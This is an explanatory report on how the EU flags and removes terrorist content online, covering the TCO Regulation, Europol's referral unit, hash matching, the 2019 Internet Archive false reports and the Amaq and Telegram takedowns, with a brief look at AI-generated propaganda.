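# The EU's system for flagging and removing terrorist content, and what it can teach about machine-generated propaganda

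## Terrorist content, the parties involved and the ways it is removed

European Union law defines terrorist content as material that incites people to commit terrorist offences, recruits them for such offences or teaches them the methods. The EU has worked to stop it spreading online since 2015, at first through voluntary arrangements with internet companies. That year Europol, the EU's agency for police cooperation, set up the EU Internet Referral Unit (EU IRU), which searches for such material and flags it to the companies that store it. Binding rules followed in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), or TCO Regulation, which has applied since June 2022 and allows national authorities to order a company to take an item down within one hour. The voluntary and binding instruments are both now in use, and the larger platforms also run their own detection systems, which find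 far more than the authorities do.

### What the law covers

The TCO Regulation defines terrorist content by its relation to terrorist offences. Material falls under the definition if it does at least one of these things:

- incites people to commit a terrorist offence, directly or indirectly (by glorifying past attacks, for instance), and so causes a danger that someone will commit one;
- solicits a person or group to commit such an offence or contribute to it;
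- solicits people to take part in the activities of a terrorist group;
- gives instruction in making or using weapons, explosives or hazardous substances, or in other methods, for the purpose of a terrorist offence;
- threatens a terrorist offence.

A 2017 directive on combating terrorism defines the offences. It lists serious acts, from attacks on people's lives to interference with information systems, that become terrorist offences when the perpetrator aims to intimidate a population, coerce a government or international organisation, or destabilise a country's basic structures.

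Material published for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism, is not terrorist content. Nor are polemical or controversial views expressed in a public debate. An authority has to establish the true purpose of the publication, so the same footage can be terrorist content on one page and lawful on another. When the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 officials, company staff and outside experts about the regulation, it heard of a university that had posted a video for teaching that would otherwise clearly have counted as terrorist content.

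Propaganda is a much wider category, and most of it is lawful. A sympathetic history of an armed movement, a lecture on the injustice of a war or a meme about the decay of society can draw people towards violence without advocating an offence, recruiting for a group or explaining a method. The European Court of Human Rights protects speech that offends, shocks or disturbs, and according to FRA's summary of its case law, expressing sympathy alone does not forfeit that protection. Officials often use the term "violent extremism" for what falls below the terrorist threshold, but the European Commission notes in *ProtectEU* (2026), its agenda for countering terrorism, that the term has no legal definition at EU level.

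The definition of terrorist content is least clear on glorification. Whether a post glorifies an attack depends largely on what its author meant, which is hard to establish from the post alone, and most of the national officials FRA interviewed wanted a clearer definition. Some issue removal orders only in clear cases, and the clearest are those involving a known group. Under the regulation, a link to an organisation on the EU's sanctions list is an important factor in the assessment but isn't decisive. In practice, officials told FRA, they can automatically treat anything that Islamic State or al-Qaeda has made, or that promotes them, as terrorist content. Officials can therefore decide many cases by a group's logo, even where the wording of the law would leave them open. Far-right material more often consists of memes and in-jokes with no listed group behind them, and authorities find it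 harder to deal with. Of the removal orders that authorities had sent through Europol's transmission system by March 2025, about 84 per cent concerned jihadist content and about 13 per cent right-wing content, though the imbalance also reflects the fact that police forces prioritise jihadist attacks.

Companies set their own rules on terrorist content, and these are often broader than the legal definition. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that Facebook and Instagram bar content that praises, supports or represents people or groups engaging in terrorist activity or organised hate. The content does not have to cause a danger of an offence. A company can therefore delete a post that no authority could have ordered it to delete, and voluntary flagging depends on that difference.

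### The parties

Europol flags material but cannot order its removal. Each member state designates the authorities that hold that power. These include police forces, intelligence services, prosecutors, media regulators and, in a few countries, courts. Two bodies often share the work. In Ireland, the police issue the orders, while the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, oversees the protective measures that companies take and imposes penalties (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). Germany divides the tasks similarly between its federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt, and its federal network regulator. Since July 2023, Europol has run PERCI, a common system through which authorities send their notices and orders and check that a removal will not disrupt another country's investigation.

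The notices and orders go to hosting providers, which are companies that store material supplied by their users, such as social networks, video sites and file stores. The TCO Regulation applies to any provider with a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users there, wherever its headquarters are. It covers only material that providers make available to the public, which excludes email, private messaging and groups in which a person decides whom to admit. Several providers cooperate in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that runs a shared database of file fingerprints.

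A model provider is a company that develops an AI model or offers it to users. The model generates new text, pictures or video when a user requests it, and that user may be the only person who ever sees the result. One company can be both a model provider and a hosting provider. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* include annual reports on Facebook, Instagram and Threads under the TCO Regulation, and separate reports under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. If someone generates a video with one company's model and posts it on another company's network, the second company is the hosting provider and receives the authorities' notice.

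### Four ways an item comes down

A referral is a notice in which Europol or a national authority asks a company to check an item against the company's own terms. The company decides, and the TCO Regulation attaches no penalty to a refusal. Because the company applies its own terms, a referral can also cover material that is not legally terrorist content. Officials told FRA that companies generally respond within 24 hours and that a referral takes less effort than a removal order, which needs written reasons. Most of these officials prefer referrals. According to the European Commission, member states' authorities had sent more than 97,900 referrals and 2,032 removal orders by December 2025, or about 48 referrals for every order.

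A removal order binds the company. A national authority sends it with the exact web address of the item and a statement of why the item is terrorist content, and the company must delete the item, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour. The company can contest the order only afterwards, unless the order contains manifest errors or lacks necessary details. In Germany, removal orders are much rarer than referrals. According to the *Transparency Report as per Article 8 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) from the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, the Bundeskriminalamt sent 29,792 referrals in 2025, for criminal content in general and not only terrorist content, and later found 93.2 per cent of the items gone. It issued 245 removal orders that year, and companies acted on all but two. It had issued 482 in 2024. The regulator's *Publication of Transparency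 Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the drop to referrals, because more of the content had disappeared before an order became necessary.

Hash matching lets a company find terrorist content without receiving a notice. A hash is a short string computed from a file and used to identify it. A company can compare the hash of each new upload with the hashes of items already judged to be terrorist content. Perceptual hashes, which change little when a picture or video changes little, can also catch near-copies. The method is fast and spares moderators from watching the same video again, but it finds only copies or near-copies of items already in the database. GIFCT's database serves its member companies. Europol is to build a European database, which the European Commission wants both authorities and hosting providers to use.

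For everything else, a platform depends on its own detection. The main tool is the classifier, a program that predicts from an item's content whether it belongs to a category, without needing a known copy. Developers train it on examples, and it applies their patterns to new uploads. The hosting providers that the Bundesnetzagentur surveyed also use keyword lists in various languages, software that detects telltale combinations of emojis, user reports, and moderators who check whatever the software rates as high risk.

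FRA found that the great majority of terrorist content removals start with the companies' own tools, both in general and on large social networks in particular. It counts hash matching among those tools, so its finding does not show what share is due to classifiers. In December 2024 a Meta spokesman said the company had taken steps to remove almost all terrorist content on Facebook before anyone reported it (Tar and Figueiredo, 2024, *Meta takes steps to tackle terrorist content on Facebook*). The day before, the Irish regulator had given Facebook three months to put measures against such content in place. Meta publishes a "proactive rate", the share of the violating content it acted on that it had found before users reported it. The rate excludes content that nobody found, so it can be close to 100 per cent while a good deal of material stays up.

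Wrongful removals are just as hard to count. The Bundesnetzagentur reports that German hosting providers took down 10,562 items in 2025 through protective measures under the regulation. They received 42 complaints from users and restored the content in seven cases. The low number of complaints may mean few mistakes, but FRA warns that companies may tell users too little about a removal for complaints to work well.

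### One video, removed four times

Suppose a supporter of Islamic State makes a two-minute video. It carries the group's logo, praises an old attack on a railway station and calls on viewers to carry out another. The steps below follow the rules and German practice.

On Monday morning he uploads it to a large video platform. The file is new, so its hash matches no known hash. The platform's classifier gives it a high risk score because of the logo and the wording of the speech. A moderator watches it and agrees, and the platform deletes it under its own terms of service. The platform also adds the video's hash to the GIFCT database.

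By then other supporters have saved the file. One of them tries to post it that afternoon on a social network that checks uploads against the same database. The hash matches, and the network blocks the upload before anyone sees it. Nobody at the network has to assess the video, because the moderator at the video platform has already done so.

Someone uploads another copy to a file-sharing site that does no matching. An officer at the Bundeskriminalamt finds the link on Tuesday and sends the site a referral through PERCI. The site's staff check the video against their terms, which forbid the promotion of violence, and delete it the same evening.

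The officer has also found the video on a small web host in the Netherlands and sent a referral there, but nobody answers. The Bundeskriminalamt checks after two working days whether terrorist content it has flagged is gone. On Thursday the page is still up, so the Bundeskriminalamt issues a removal order that gives the page's address and explains that the video incites terrorist offences. It sends a copy to the Dutch authority, which may examine whether the order seriously infringes the regulation or fundamental rights. The host knows the procedure from earlier orders and deletes the video within the hour.

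Two copies remain. One is in a private chat group, where the regulation does not apply. A university lecturer has lawfully posted the other on a public teaching page. Its hash matches that of every copy the supporters posted, because a hash is computed only from the file, regardless of why someone published it. A platform that relied on matching alone would delete the lecturer's copy with the rest.

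The moderator's decision on Monday could serve for every later upload of the same file, at any company that used the database. This saves the most work when many uploads are copies of a few items. The European system developed around a limited stock of films, magazines and statements that supporters copied many times. If a thousand uploads are copies of one file, a person can judge one and matching can deal with the other 999. A generative model can alter or regenerate the same script to produce a thousand variants with the same message. Where the variants differ enough to escape matching, each needs a separate judgement from a classifier or a person. Referrals and removal orders don't reduce this work, because each has to identify particular content in a particular place. The European Commission already plans to work with Europol on identifying AI-generated propaganda. Can a system built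 to handle many copies of a few items still work when most uploads are different?

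## Europol's referral unit: how flagging works and what it has achieved

The EU IRU grew out of Check the Web, a shared database of online terrorist propaganda that the German government started in 2007 for police across the EU. According to Vieth's history of the project, published by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch (2017), analysts entered about 10,000 documents and people between 2007 and 2015. That was little more than 1,200 entries a year, few enough for experts to catalogue by hand. The project did not include asking companies to delete material.

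After gunmen in Paris attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo and a Jewish supermarket in January 2015, the EU's justice and interior ministers instructed Europol on 12 March to set up a unit to reduce the amount and impact of terrorist and violent extremist material online. Their model was a referral unit that British counter-terrorism police had run since 2010. In April, before the Europol unit started work in July, the heads of government asked Europol to seek the removal of pages on which smugglers advertise to migrants as well. This has remained a small part of the unit's work. In 2019 it assessed 831 items concerning illegal immigration services and 25,453 concerning terrorism or violent extremism (Riehle, 2020, *EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report for 2019*). The unit did not extend its referrals from jihadist to right-wing content until 2021.

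For almost two years the unit relied on this political mandate, until a new Europol Regulation, (EU) 2016/794, took effect in May 2017. Article 4(1)(m) allows Europol to support member states against terrorism and certain other crimes that people commit, promote or facilitate online. This includes referring content to the companies concerned for their "voluntary consideration" of whether it complies with their own terms and conditions. Europol's *2021 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2022) cites this article as the legal basis for the unit's referrals.

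### From a link to a decision

The unit's experts search public websites and platforms for propaganda, and national authorities send them more links. Members of the public cannot report to Europol directly. The experts search selectively, and in 2021 they gave priority to three jihadist organisations (Islamic State, al-Qaeda and the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham). Within that material they looked first at official media outlets, the accounts that did most to spread it, and anything connected with a recent attack or a leader's speech. The unit had chosen its targets similarly from the start. Europol (2016) listed the attacks in Paris, Brussels, Magnanville and Orlando as events it had concentrated on, and said its main objective was to be relevant during the "viral" time of the propaganda.

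Before the unit refers any item, an expert checks it by hand against Europol's list of crimes, the EU directive on combating terrorism and the terms of service of the company that stores it. Because companies' terms differ, the same file may qualify for referral on one site but not on another. Experts also save propaganda in Check the Web, where investigators can still consult it after a company has deleted the original.

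Before sending a referral, Europol checks that removing the content would not disturb an investigation, a step police call deconfliction. Suppose Spanish officers are watching an account to find out who runs it, and Danish officers, unaware of this, want it removed. If the company deletes the account, the Spanish lose their source and whoever runs it learns that it has been noticed. To prevent this, Europol built the Internet Referral Management application (IRMa), a forerunner of PERCI, through which its own experts and national units sent their referrals. Each could see what the others had already reported, which also kept companies from receiving the same notice several times.

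The referral contains the exact address of each item and the expert's assessment, including the terrorist offence the expert believes the item involves. The assessment is therefore a legal argument, but the company decides under its own terms. Referrals "are not enforceable acts", according to Europol's *2023 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2025).

Europol then records the result. *German police launches national internet referral unit* (2019), an article that draws on a German government reply to members of parliament, reports that the IRMa application kept every link, whether or not the company had acted, and regularly checked whether the content was still accessible. These checks show that content has gone but not why. A moderator may have deleted it because of the referral, the company's own software may have found it in the meantime, the user may have taken it down, or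 the whole site may have closed.

### The figures and their limits

Europol has changed what it counts several times, so the totals below do not form a single series. The figures for 2022 come from Europol's *2022 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2024).

| Period | What the figure counts | Platforms | Share removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 to July 2016 | over 11,000 messages processed for referral | 31 | 91.4% | Europol |
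| July 2015 to October 2016 | 15,421 removal requests | at least 31 | 88.9% | Statewatch |
| July 2015 to early 2019 | 96,166 referrals | – | 84% | *German police launches national internet referral unit* |
| 2019 | 25,453 items assessed | – | – | Riehle |
| 2022 | 21,061 unique items fit for referral | 143 | – | Europol |
| 2023 | 16,082 unique items fit for referral | 133 | – | Europol |

By April 2016 the unit had assessed more than 4,700 posts and sent over 3,200 referrals, according to Ars Technica's *Europol’s online censorship unit is haphazard and unaccountable says NGO*. The experts evidently did not refer every post they assessed.

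The removal rates in the table are cumulative, so they understate the decline. Companies had removed 88.9 per cent of 15,421 items by October 2016 and 84 per cent of 96,166 by early 2019, so they removed only about 83 per cent of the items referred in between. A likely reason is that the unit at first sent referrals through IRMa only to large providers, but had expanded its list to 212 companies by 2019. Many of the added companies probably had few or no moderators. The trend after that is unknown, because the unit's reports on 2021, 2022 and 2023 contain no removal rate.

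The unit judged 24 per cent fewer items fit for referral in 2023 than in 2022. The 2023 total was about 64 items per working day, and an expert had assessed each one by hand. National authorities now flag much more than Europol does. They sent almost 190,000 referrals through PERCI between July 2023 and October 2026, according to a European Commission evaluation covered in The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026).

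Even a complete series of removal rates would leave out most of the unit's effect. The unit's main stated aim was to act while propaganda was spreading, but the published rates don't reflect how long an item stayed online or how many people saw it. A video that a company deletes after ten minutes counts the same as one it deletes after ten days and 50,000 views, so the unit could get better or worse at its main aim without any change in the rate.

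Re-uploads can even improve the figures. Suppose a company removes a film after a referral, and supporters then post it at five new addresses. If the unit refers all five and the company behind each one deletes the film, the statistics show six successes out of six, although the film was available to the public at six addresses. EU officials knew about the problem before the unit opened. Vieth cites a Council document of March 2015 to show that removed material reappears elsewhere, often several times. He also describes an early idea for a filter that would recognise removed content when someone uploaded it again in slightly altered form.

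The rate is also not evidence that the removals were correct. It measures how often companies acted after reading a police expert's opinion, and they may have agreed with that opinion or merely deferred to it. Since the unit chooses what to refer, it could raise the rate by sending only the most obvious cases. In March 2017, the European Commission announced that companies had removed 90 per cent of the content Europol referred to them. Cornelia Ernst, a member of the European Parliament, later asked the Commission what proportion of the referred content was illegal (Ernst, 2017, *EU Internet Forum and content removal*). The removal rate cannot be used to answer her question, because companies judge the content by their terms of service.

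### Joint action days

Several times a year the unit brings together officers from different countries, at Europol or remotely, for what it calls a Referral Action Day. Some of these follow one subject across many platforms. Others focus on a single platform, and the company that runs it helps organise them and afterwards discusses with Europol how terrorists have been using its service. The scale varies a good deal. On 20 November 2018 the participants referred 7,393 items, according to Riehle (2019), in *12th Referral Action Day*. An action with TikTok, which Europol dates to 28 September 2023, led to 2,145 items being flagged.

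The largest referral action so far dealt with audio. Hungary proposed it and led it with the EU IRU, and officers from 13 countries took part. Europol (2026) reports that they spent weeks collecting speeches by terrorist leaders, songs praising violence and nashids, a form of Islamic chant that jihadist groups often use in propaganda. After checking for conflicts with investigations, they referred 17,298 links on 40 platforms on 3 March 2026. By the time Europol announced the action, companies had removed 77 per cent of the content, leaving roughly 4,000 links.

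The recordings behind these links run to more than 1,100 hours. One person listening for eight hours a day would need about 138 days to hear them all, and would have to know the language and the context, since a song in praise of martyrs can sound like any other religious or folk song. But the average recording lasts less than four minutes, and supporters tend to post popular songs many times. Europol does not state how many different recordings there were. If there were only a few hundred, officers could judge each one once and spend the rest of their time finding copies, which would take far less listening than judging 17,298 different songs.

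Two other actions in 2026 concerned material that comes less from organised media outlets. In June and July investigators from nine countries referred about 4,340 links to content from The Com, a network of groups that Europol (2026) classes as nihilistic violent extremism. They also hoped to find new leads and make platforms more aware of what these groups produce. In November Europol announced that authorities from 16 countries had flagged more than 9,000 links on 47 gaming and social media platforms. *Violent role-playing in games flagged as tool for terrorism, Europol informs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the targets as players who recreate terrorist organisations inside video games, act as their members and restage attacks. A similar action on 13 November 2025 involved eight countries and, by Europol's count, about 5,408 links to jihadist content, 1,070 to violent right-wing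 content and 105 to racist and xenophobic content.

Role-players produce much of this material themselves, so the unit's old method of watching a few official outlets is less useful. Officers have to search the work of many small producers, and they still have to assess each item and record its web address. A joint action makes this possible mainly by adding people for a few weeks.

### Requests for removal without a court ruling

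Vieth's main objection to the unit in 2017 was that police were asking companies to remove speech that no court had found illegal. He argued that this was deliberate. In January 2015 the EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator had advised governments to work with companies' terms and conditions because these "often go further than national legislation". The authorities could therefore get lawful material taken down without defending a ban on it in parliament or in court.

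Vieth also criticised the procedure, in which Europol and the company each assessed an item but outsiders could inspect neither assessment. He found no judicial or parliamentary control over the decisions, no ombudsman, and no right for users to object or to learn what had happened. He expected the range of targets to grow once the system existed, and took the early addition of migrant smuggling as a sign of this. He wrote that such political influence over the media would cause an outcry if the unit dealt with newspapers instead of Facebook and YouTube.

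Europol replies that it only flags posts, as any user could, and that the company decides whether to remove them under rules its users have accepted. The Journal reported that Wil van Gemert, then Europol's deputy director, defended the unit on these grounds. He said that when the unit finds something on Twitter or Google, it refers the item to the company as a breach of the company's own rules. Companies agreed with about 90 per cent of the referrals, he said, and had removed more than 45,000 messages since the summer of 2015.

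Some of Vieth's points are weaker now than when he wrote. The unit's reports on 2022 and 2023 describe a policy of referring only content that constitutes a terrorist offence under the 2017 directive, and each referral has to name the offence. If the experts follow this policy, they no longer use companies' terms to target lawful speech. The European Parliament now also scrutinises Europol under the Europol Regulation, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how the agency handles personal data. But this supervision covers the agency's work as a whole. It gives someone whose post has been removed no way to challenge the expert's assessment, which is still the view of a police agency.

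The disagreement is about how free companies are to refuse. Formally they are entirely free, and even in the first year they left more than 8 per cent of the content online. But when a police agency tells a company that a post is a terrorist offence, this carries more weight than a user's complaint, especially if the company is small and has no lawyers. The removal rate would be high if the experts were nearly always right, but also if companies seldom dared to disagree. Someone independent would have to review a sample of the referrals to distinguish between these explanations. In April 2019 the recipient of a large batch of notices published its own review, and the result was bad for the police.

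### The Internet Archive, April 2019

The Internet Archive is a non-profit online library that preserves web pages, books and recordings. Its blog post *Official EU Agencies Falsely Report More Than 550 Archive.org URLs* (10 April 2019) said that within a week police had wrongly reported more than 550 of the Archive's addresses as terrorist propaganda. Some were among the site's most visited pages. bit-tech (2019) lists examples: the index pages for all the Archive's texts and television programmes, books from Project Gutenberg, material from the Smithsonian, scientific articles, debates on the American parliamentary channel C-SPAN, and a US Army War College report on drug trafficking in West Africa.

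The notices came from email addresses ending in europol.europa.eu, and the Archive at first mistakenly named the EU IRU as the sender. Europol's spokesman, Jan Op Gen Oorth, told bit-tech that the French national referral unit had assessed the 25 web addresses in the blog post and sent them through IRMa. National units used IRMa's email addresses but applied their own criteria, and Europol asked them to sign their messages so that companies would know who was writing. It is unclear whether the French unit signed its messages. The Archive corrected its post and attributed all roughly 550 web addresses to the French unit.

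Accounts of the deadline also differ. The BBC's *Internet Archive denies hosting 'terrorist' content* reported that the notices gave the Archive one hour to comply. In its own post, the Archive mentions one hour only as the limit in the proposed law that the European Parliament was about to vote on, which became the TCO Regulation, and argues that such a limit would force it to delete items before checking them. The only deadline it reports from an actual notice is 24 hours, in a separate notice sent on 8 April by OCLCTIC, the French police office for cybercrime. That notice concerned a commentary on the Quran, which the French unit had also included in one of its lists, and warned that France might block the site if the item stayed up.

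The Archive could refuse a referral without penalty, but OCLCTIC was using a 2014 French law that let it order internet providers to block a page if the host had not removed it within 24 hours. Most of the mistaken notices had arrived between midnight and 3 a.m. in California (9 a.m. to noon in Paris), when the Archive was closed, so even an honest attempt to meet a short deadline would have been difficult.

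It remains unclear how the French unit came to report these pages, and it had not replied to the BBC when the story appeared. Some of the errors may have occurred because an officer reported an index page instead of an individual text, since an index of millions of books may well lead to a few terrorist texts. It is harder to explain the reports of scientific articles and C-SPAN debates this way. bit-tech assumed that software had picked the addresses, but offered no evidence.

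France sends so many notices that careless checking is plausible. PHAROS, the French police platform that collects reports of illegal content, was connected to IRMa in February 2018 and had entered 69,937 items by the end of that year, according to the French interior ministry's answer to a parliamentary question (Bessot Ballot, 2019, *Lutte contre la diffusion en ligne de contenus à caractère terroriste*). In 2019 it sent Europol an average of 28,350 links a quarter, according to another reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The total for the year was about 113,000, more than the EU IRU had referred in its first three and a half years.

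France did have an independent reviewer for its formal requests. Alexandre Linden, a member of the data protection authority CNIL, checked whether OCLCTIC's demands to remove content, block it or delist it from search engines were justified. Linden's *Rapport d'activité 2019* reports that he examined 18,177 demands between February and December 2019 and did not formally object to any of them. The total matches the number OCLCTIC issued, so he apparently saw them all, presumably including the one about the Quran commentary. The report does not mention the Internet Archive.

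However, his clean result has little bearing on the 550 addresses. Only 4,332 of the demands he examined asked a company to remove terrorist content, while PHAROS sent Europol about 113,000 links that year, so he cannot have been reviewing those links as well. The French system independently checked demands backed by the threat of blocking, but apparently not the much larger number of voluntary notices.

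Linden's figures for earlier years also show that terrorist content is harder to judge than child abuse images. In five years he disagreed with the police about the content of an item in only 11 cases, all concerning terrorism. They never disagreed about child abuse images, which made up most of the demands he reviewed in 2019. Of the 11 cases, the police gave way in six, Linden gave way in one, and an administrative court annulled the measures in four similar ones.

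The Archive did not comply with the French notices, and more kept arriving. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that France carried out its threat to block the site. The Archive had a few staff who dealt with police requests, and it was willing to make the dispute public. A company that deleted whatever the police listed would have removed a large part of a public library, and those deletions would have raised the removal rate.

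Europol and the Archive later worked together. On 14 July 2021 the EU IRU held an action day on the platform with police from seven countries, which Counter-IED Report's *EUROPOL* lists as Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and the United Kingdom. Although the Archive had earlier received hundreds of false reports, it also held real terrorist propaganda. The officers referred videos, audio recordings and digital magazines by Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their affiliates, and asked the Archive to review them against its terms of service, as Counter Terror Business' *Jihadist content targeted on Internet Archive platform* describes.

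## The operations against Amaq and Telegram: removal and relocation

Because supporters can re-post what a company removes after a referral, European authorities also targeted the means of distribution in 2018 and 2019. In April 2018 police seized servers behind Amaq, the news agency through which Islamic State claimed its attacks. In November 2019 the messaging app Telegram, on which the group had come to depend, worked with Europol to delete thousands of accounts, channels and bots (automated accounts). Amaq was back online within a week, but the Telegram deletions did lasting damage.

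### Amaq's servers, April 2018

*EU judicial and law enforcement authorities join forces to disrupt terrorist propaganda* (2019), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, lists two earlier police actions against Amaq. The first targeted Amaq's mobile app and websites in August 2016, and Spain led the second in June 2017. The servers that Spain's Guardia Civil seized in 2017 had logged more than 200 million visits by some 52,000 possible consumers of propaganda, and helped police to identify radicalised people in 133 countries.

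The next operation began on 25 April 2018. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria assists in takedown of 'Islamic State' propaganda machine* reports that the Belgian federal prosecutor led it, the EU IRU coordinated it, and eight countries took part, including Canada and the United States. Besides Amaq, the operation targeted al-Bayan radio, the website Halumu and the Nashir news service, which redistributes Islamic State's official output. Manila Bulletin's *EU, US police cripple Islamic State media mouthpieces* reports that police seized servers in six countries, and that the prosecutor wanted to arrest the administrators as well as disable the servers.

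This was a criminal investigation, so it did not depend on any company's consent. National prosecutors and judges can seize servers, which Europol cannot, and can ask their counterparts abroad to do the same. In a similar operation in 2024, they used European Investigation Orders, which apply between EU countries, and requests for mutual legal assistance, which are usually used with countries outside the EU.

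Europol's director, Rob Wainwright, said the operation had "punched a big hole" in the group's ability to spread propaganda. But Euronews (2018) also quoted Charlie Winter, a researcher at King's College London, who pointed out that Amaq had already published more than a dozen items through a different channel. ICCT's *Assessing Europol's Operation Against ISIS' Propaganda* (2018) records that al-Bayan's website returned on 29 April and Amaq's on 1 May. One of the new Amaq addresses was Libertie.eu. The people running these sites had practice in moving them, as the monitoring organisation MEMRI had counted more than 20 Amaq websites and more than 30 for al-Bayan over the years.

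The operation had little effect on the flow of propaganda because the websites were not the source. ICCT describes distribution in concentric circles. A few core Telegram channels, open only to vetted members, received new material first. Those members passed it on to channels with hundreds or thousands of subscribers, and supporters copied it from there to the public web. The seizures removed sites in the outermost circle, while the core channels kept publishing at their usual rate. ICCT therefore expected any lasting benefit to come from the data on the servers. Eurojust later claimed another benefit, that the group, having lost its websites, relied more heavily on social media and messaging apps, where investigators could concentrate their efforts.

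### Telegram, November 2019

Islamic State moved its whole media distribution to Telegram at the end of 2015. *Mapping Terrorist Exploitation*, from the British security research centre CREST, explains that Twitter and Facebook had become inhospitable to jihadists. Telegram also deleted the group's channels, and by its own count banned 106,573 channels and bots between December 2016 and May 2018. But Online Jihad's *Media Mujahidin on Telegram* (2019) found that the jihadist network there was still vast and functional in the first five months of 2019. An earlier round of deletions had mostly inconvenienced outside commentators, who could see only the peripheral channels.

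The EU IRU then changed its method. In December 2019, one of its officials told the Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at the US Military Academy, West Point, that the unit normally started from a media file and did not look into particular accounts. With Telegram, it mapped the "core disseminators", the people whose main activity was spreading the group's material.

The action took place on 21 and 22 November 2019, as the unit's 16th Referral Action Day. Kuner (2019) names Google, Twitter, Instagram, Dropbox and Files.fm among the nine companies that took part with Telegram. Officers from 12 member states helped refer more than 26,000 items, including accounts, channels, videos and publications. Legally, these were ordinary referrals. A Belgian-led criminal investigation ran alongside, and the Guardia Civil arrested a man in Spain suspected of being a core disseminator. According to the EU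 IRU official, the police and the referral specialists timed their work to coincide but kept it separate.

Telegram deleted 2,096 accounts and bots on 22 November 2019 and 2,959 the next day, compared with the usual 200 to 300 a day, according to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*. It had deleted 3,276 on a single day in December 2018, with much less effect. The 2019 deletions seem to have been more effective because they included administrators' accounts, which silenced dozens of Nashir channels overnight. The few surviving channels advertised replacements, but Telegram soon deleted most of those as well.

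At a press conference on 25 November, the Belgian prosecutor Eric Van Der Sypt said that, for the time being and as far as he knew, "IS is not present on the internet anymore" (WNYC's *Islamic State 'Not Present On The Internet Anymore' Following European Operation*). This was an exaggeration even then, since the group had released a handful of new statements.

### Fewer followers and shorter lives

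Amarasingam, Maher and Winter examined the effect on Telegram in CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. They compared the November 2019 action with an earlier Europol action day on Telegram in October 2018. After the earlier one, activity dipped only modestly and supporters shared more links to other platforms. After November 2019 both posts and links fell sharply and stayed low. Supporters did try to rebuild:

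| Channels created after the action | October 2018 | November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average lifespan | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts per day | 4.6 | 56.8 |

If these averages are representative, a channel from 2018 published about 1,400 posts in its lifetime and one from 2019 about 800, even though the 2019 operators posted twelve times as fast. The researchers attribute the difference to sustained pressure. Telegram kept deleting new channels after the action day.

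Some of the fall in posts would probably have happened anyway. Islamic State lost its last territory in March 2019 and both its leader and its spokesman in October, and its official output had been shrinking since the start of the year. The channels' lifespans are better evidence that the removals had an effect, because a channel that puts out 57 posts a day and disappears after a fortnight has not run out of material.

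Research on Twitter supports the same conclusion. In *Disrupting Daesh*, Conway and colleagues tracked 722 accounts that supported Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban, between February and April 2017. They found the accounts by hand and with software, and recorded when Twitter suspended each one. Twitter suspended more than a quarter of the Islamic State accounts before they were five days old and about 65 per cent before they were 70 days old. It suspended under 20 per cent of the other accounts before they were 70 days old. The real rate was higher, because Twitter suspended some accounts within minutes, before the researchers could record them.

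Short-lived accounts had no time to gather followers. The median Islamic State account had 14, compared with 177 in a 2014 study of similar accounts. The group was also weaker on the ground in 2017 than in 2014, which may explain part of the drop. But other jihadist accounts on the same platform in the same weeks had 13 times as many followers as the Islamic State ones. The other jihadist accounts were a convenience sample, so the exact ratio means little, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Islamic State supporters had once found each other on Twitter through logos, nicknames and the site's recommendations, but Conway and colleagues concluded that this community was now almost non-existent.

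### Where the supporters went

Many of the supporters who left Twitter went to Telegram, so the success on Twitter contributed to the problem Europol faced in 2019. Conway and colleagues expected the group to reach fewer people on Telegram, since users needed a phone number and often a time-limited invitation to join a channel. They also thought that those who joined might be more committed and would encounter fewer other views.

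No single platform replaced Telegram after 2019. Europol's *Online Jihadist Propaganda 2020 in review* (2022) reports that supporters spread out over Rocket.Chat, Hoop Messenger, TamTam, Element and Conversations while trying to return to Telegram. TamTam and Hoop soon began to remove supporters' content, according to Europol's *Online Jihadist Propaganda 2019 in review*. The dispersal made it harder for supporters to tell which outlets were genuine. Unknown media groups took over the work of Nashir and Amaq, and different versions of an English-language magazine, *The Voice of Hind*, circulated on different platforms, each presented as the authentic one. Europol is assessing its own operation here, but supporters would probably not have quarrelled over a forged magazine if their distribution network had been intact.

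Islamic State supporters never left Telegram entirely. In February, Gluck (2020) was already asking in *Islamic State Adjusts Strategy to Remain on Telegram* whether the group's next digital home might be Telegram. In July, Criezis (2020) found in *Telegram's anti-IS Campaign* that official and unofficial propaganda was still appearing there steadily, and disputed Europol's description of a "loss of Telegram". *Migration Moments* (2020), published in November by GNET, an academic network that studies extremists' use of technology, still described the app as a central coordinating forum for supporters of both Islamic State and al-Qaeda.

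Criezis also recorded that the campaign hindered volunteers who tracked Islamic State online, an effect that the figures on posts and channels don't measure. The volunteers had joined the organisation's groups under false names, and Telegram deleted their accounts along with those of supporters. One volunteer in North America said the campaign had slowed the propaganda but "completely blinded us", and estimated the loss at six months to a year of work. Most academic researchers got their accounts back, but the volunteers worked anonymously and had no institution to vouch for them.

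The EU IRU official told CTC that the move was an opportunity for investigators. The unit had guessed which platforms supporters would try next, and people rebuilding a network in a hurry create new leads, the official said. This is plausible, and so is the volunteers' complaint that removal makes supporters harder to watch. But neither side counts the leads gained or lost, so the evidence for the complaint is largely the testimony of people whose own access suffered.

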